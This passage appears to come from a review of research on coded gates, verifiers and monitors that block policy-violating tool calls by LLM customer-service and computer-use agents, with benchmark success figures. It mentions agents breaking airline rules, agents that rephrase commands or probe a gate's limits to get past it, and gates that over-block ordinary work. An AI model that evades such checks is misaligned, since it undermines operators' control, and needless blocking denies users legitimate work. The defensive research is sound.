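Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that blocking can also help an agent finish its task. They used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4o mini had the policy in its prompt, but in 78 percent of its failures the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

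They added four gates, written in ordinary code, that read the database before the agent changes anything:

- The agent may cancel only bookings that the policy allows it to cancel.
- Changes to baggage must follow the customer's allowance.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before it changes it.

When a gate rejects a request, it returns the reason, and the agent can then try something else. The agent succeeded in 42.0 percent of 250 runs with the gates, compared with 29.6 percent of 250 runs without them. With 15 new runs per task, the success rates were 43.1 percent with the gates and 30.8 percent without. The agent solved 26 percent of tasks in all five original runs with the gates, compared with 8 percent without.

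A forbidden change leaves the database wrong, so the run would have failed even without the gate. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, and the correct result is to refuse. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 runs, while those without solved it at most once in 16. A gate can almost complete such a task by itself, but it can't do this for a spraying robot, whose task remains unfinished until it sprays.

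Success rose mainly on tasks where a gate blocked an action. On the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one request, the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be due to chance.

The gates also differed in quality. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, and in a test with five candidate gates, it was the only one whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. In one task, the agent repeatedly received the same rejection and failed all five runs.

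Reddy and colleagues also looked for cases where gates should not help. In the shop, the tools already reject many forbidden requests. The success rate on eight tasks there was 62.5 percent without gates and 57.8 percent with them. The difference could be chance, and it came largely from a bug that blocked corrected requests. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, the gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks, and the success rate stayed about the same.

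They therefore limit their claim to settings where the tools allow changes that a rule forbids, code can check the rule against current data, and the tasks lead agents to break the rule. They found only one benchmark that meets these conditions, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for. The gates also let a request through if their own code crashes, whereas a gate on dangerous equipment such as a saw should block it.

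### Why the results differ

The 5 percent and 42 percent figures measure different things. Sah and colleagues subtracted successful runs that contained a violation, while Reddy and colleagues looked only at the final database. But even judged by the final database, the language model verifier changed little and the coded gates helped.

Yu and colleagues measured overall success and safe success for their compiled gates, with a 26-billion-parameter open model as the agent. Safe success rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent on airline tasks and from 41.0 to 47.8 percent on shop tasks, although overall success on shop tasks fell slightly, from 52.4 to 50.2 percent. The gain in safe success on shop tasks almost disappears if one confirmation from the customer may cover several changes. Still, blocking actions does not have to result in low safe success.

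One difference is that code can decide the airline rules by comparing a request with the database, while Sah and colleagues' verifier had to judge the request from text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements for airline, in-car and medical assistants and found that code could enforce 74 percent of them, nearly always with simple checks. The rest included rules about tone and rules that take common sense to apply, such as one that depends on whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

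With the enforceable rules coded as gates, GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks rose from 36 to 48 percent and GPT-5's from 68 to 70 percent, though both changes could be due to chance. GPT-5's success rate as an in-car assistant rose from 59 to 72 percent, which was statistically significant. Without the gates, GPT-5 broke at least one of these rules in 20 percent of the airline tasks.

Another difference is whether the gates cover all the dangerous routes. The lookups that Sah and colleagues' verifier had to approve were an ungated route, like the second "fly" in the ungated retry. But a gate that covers every dangerous route can also block the task. In one test by Yu and colleagues, a broader rule for a workplace chat agent reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The rule blocked messages to recipients the user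 had not named, but ordinary tasks often require the agent to look up the recipient.

What the agent learns from a refusal matters too, but it can't explain the gap between the two studies, since both gave reasons. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested this separately with five Qwen models. Some agents learned only that the gate had blocked the call, while others also got the violated rule and a hint:

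| | No gate | Gate without a reason | Gate with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls, including repeats | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Telling agents why an action was refused reduced repeated attempts and helped them meet missing requirements, such as asking the customer to confirm. The difference in task success between refusals with and without reasons could be due to chance. The last row looks low partly because many of the denied actions should never happen.

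*KAIJU* (2026) argues against telling an agent why a gate blocked it. An agent that knows the reason can rephrase the command or probe the limits of the rule, so KAIJU reports only that the step failed. This is a real concern for a gate that searches commands for suspicious text, but it matters less for a gate that checks facts the agent can't change. For example, knowing that a row must be clear before spraying doesn't help an agent get past the gate when the row is occupied. In a behavior tree, a failed gate returns no reason, so a designer who wants a language model to use the reason has to write it to the blackboard.

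### Newer models and verified ways out

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the two models in the verifier tax study are small. Reddy and colleagues also tried their four gates with GPT-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that experiment.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and gave them a verified way to continue after a refusal. Before using any tool, the language model writes a plan with branches for different situations. The verifier Dafny checks that the plan follows the rules and can't get stuck. Each branch ends either with the task done or in a state that means "cannot proceed safely". While the agent works, a monitor blocks forbidden calls, and the agent can see the remaining steps of the plan. A Gated Behavior Tree also gives an agent paths to follow, taken from successful logs, but without a proof.

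The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation. Toolathlon is a set of long computer tasks, such as managing files and editing documents:

| Model and tasks | No gate | Best of three other guardrails | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
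| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

On the shop tasks, the other guardrails did no better than no guardrail, while combining a plan with a monitor nearly doubled Opus 4.6's safe success rate. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini reached 50 percent with a plan alone and 60 percent with the monitor added. Without a gate, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of Toolathlon tasks, but most of those runs broke a rule.

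SOTERIA had no violations in any test, but this follows from its design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The researchers also corrected some of the rules while reviewing the results. The extra planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents.

Their check for getting stuck requires that the plan contain no unreachable steps and that at least one way forward be open at every step. This rules out dead ends but would not by itself rule out an endless loop, since the retry tree above the bicycle also always has a next step. SOTERIA can also require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A gate that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this, so Dafny checks that the action happens on every path that ends in success.

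If the plan offers no alternative, software can look for a small change that makes the blocked action acceptable. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the request and searched for a similar, permitted request. They found one for 88 of the refusals, typically within 2 milliseconds, and each came with a proof that the gate would accept it. Most of the changes were to send a refund to the original payment method. A robot's software could similarly lower a speed to the permitted limit. The search ran only after the tasks had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown.
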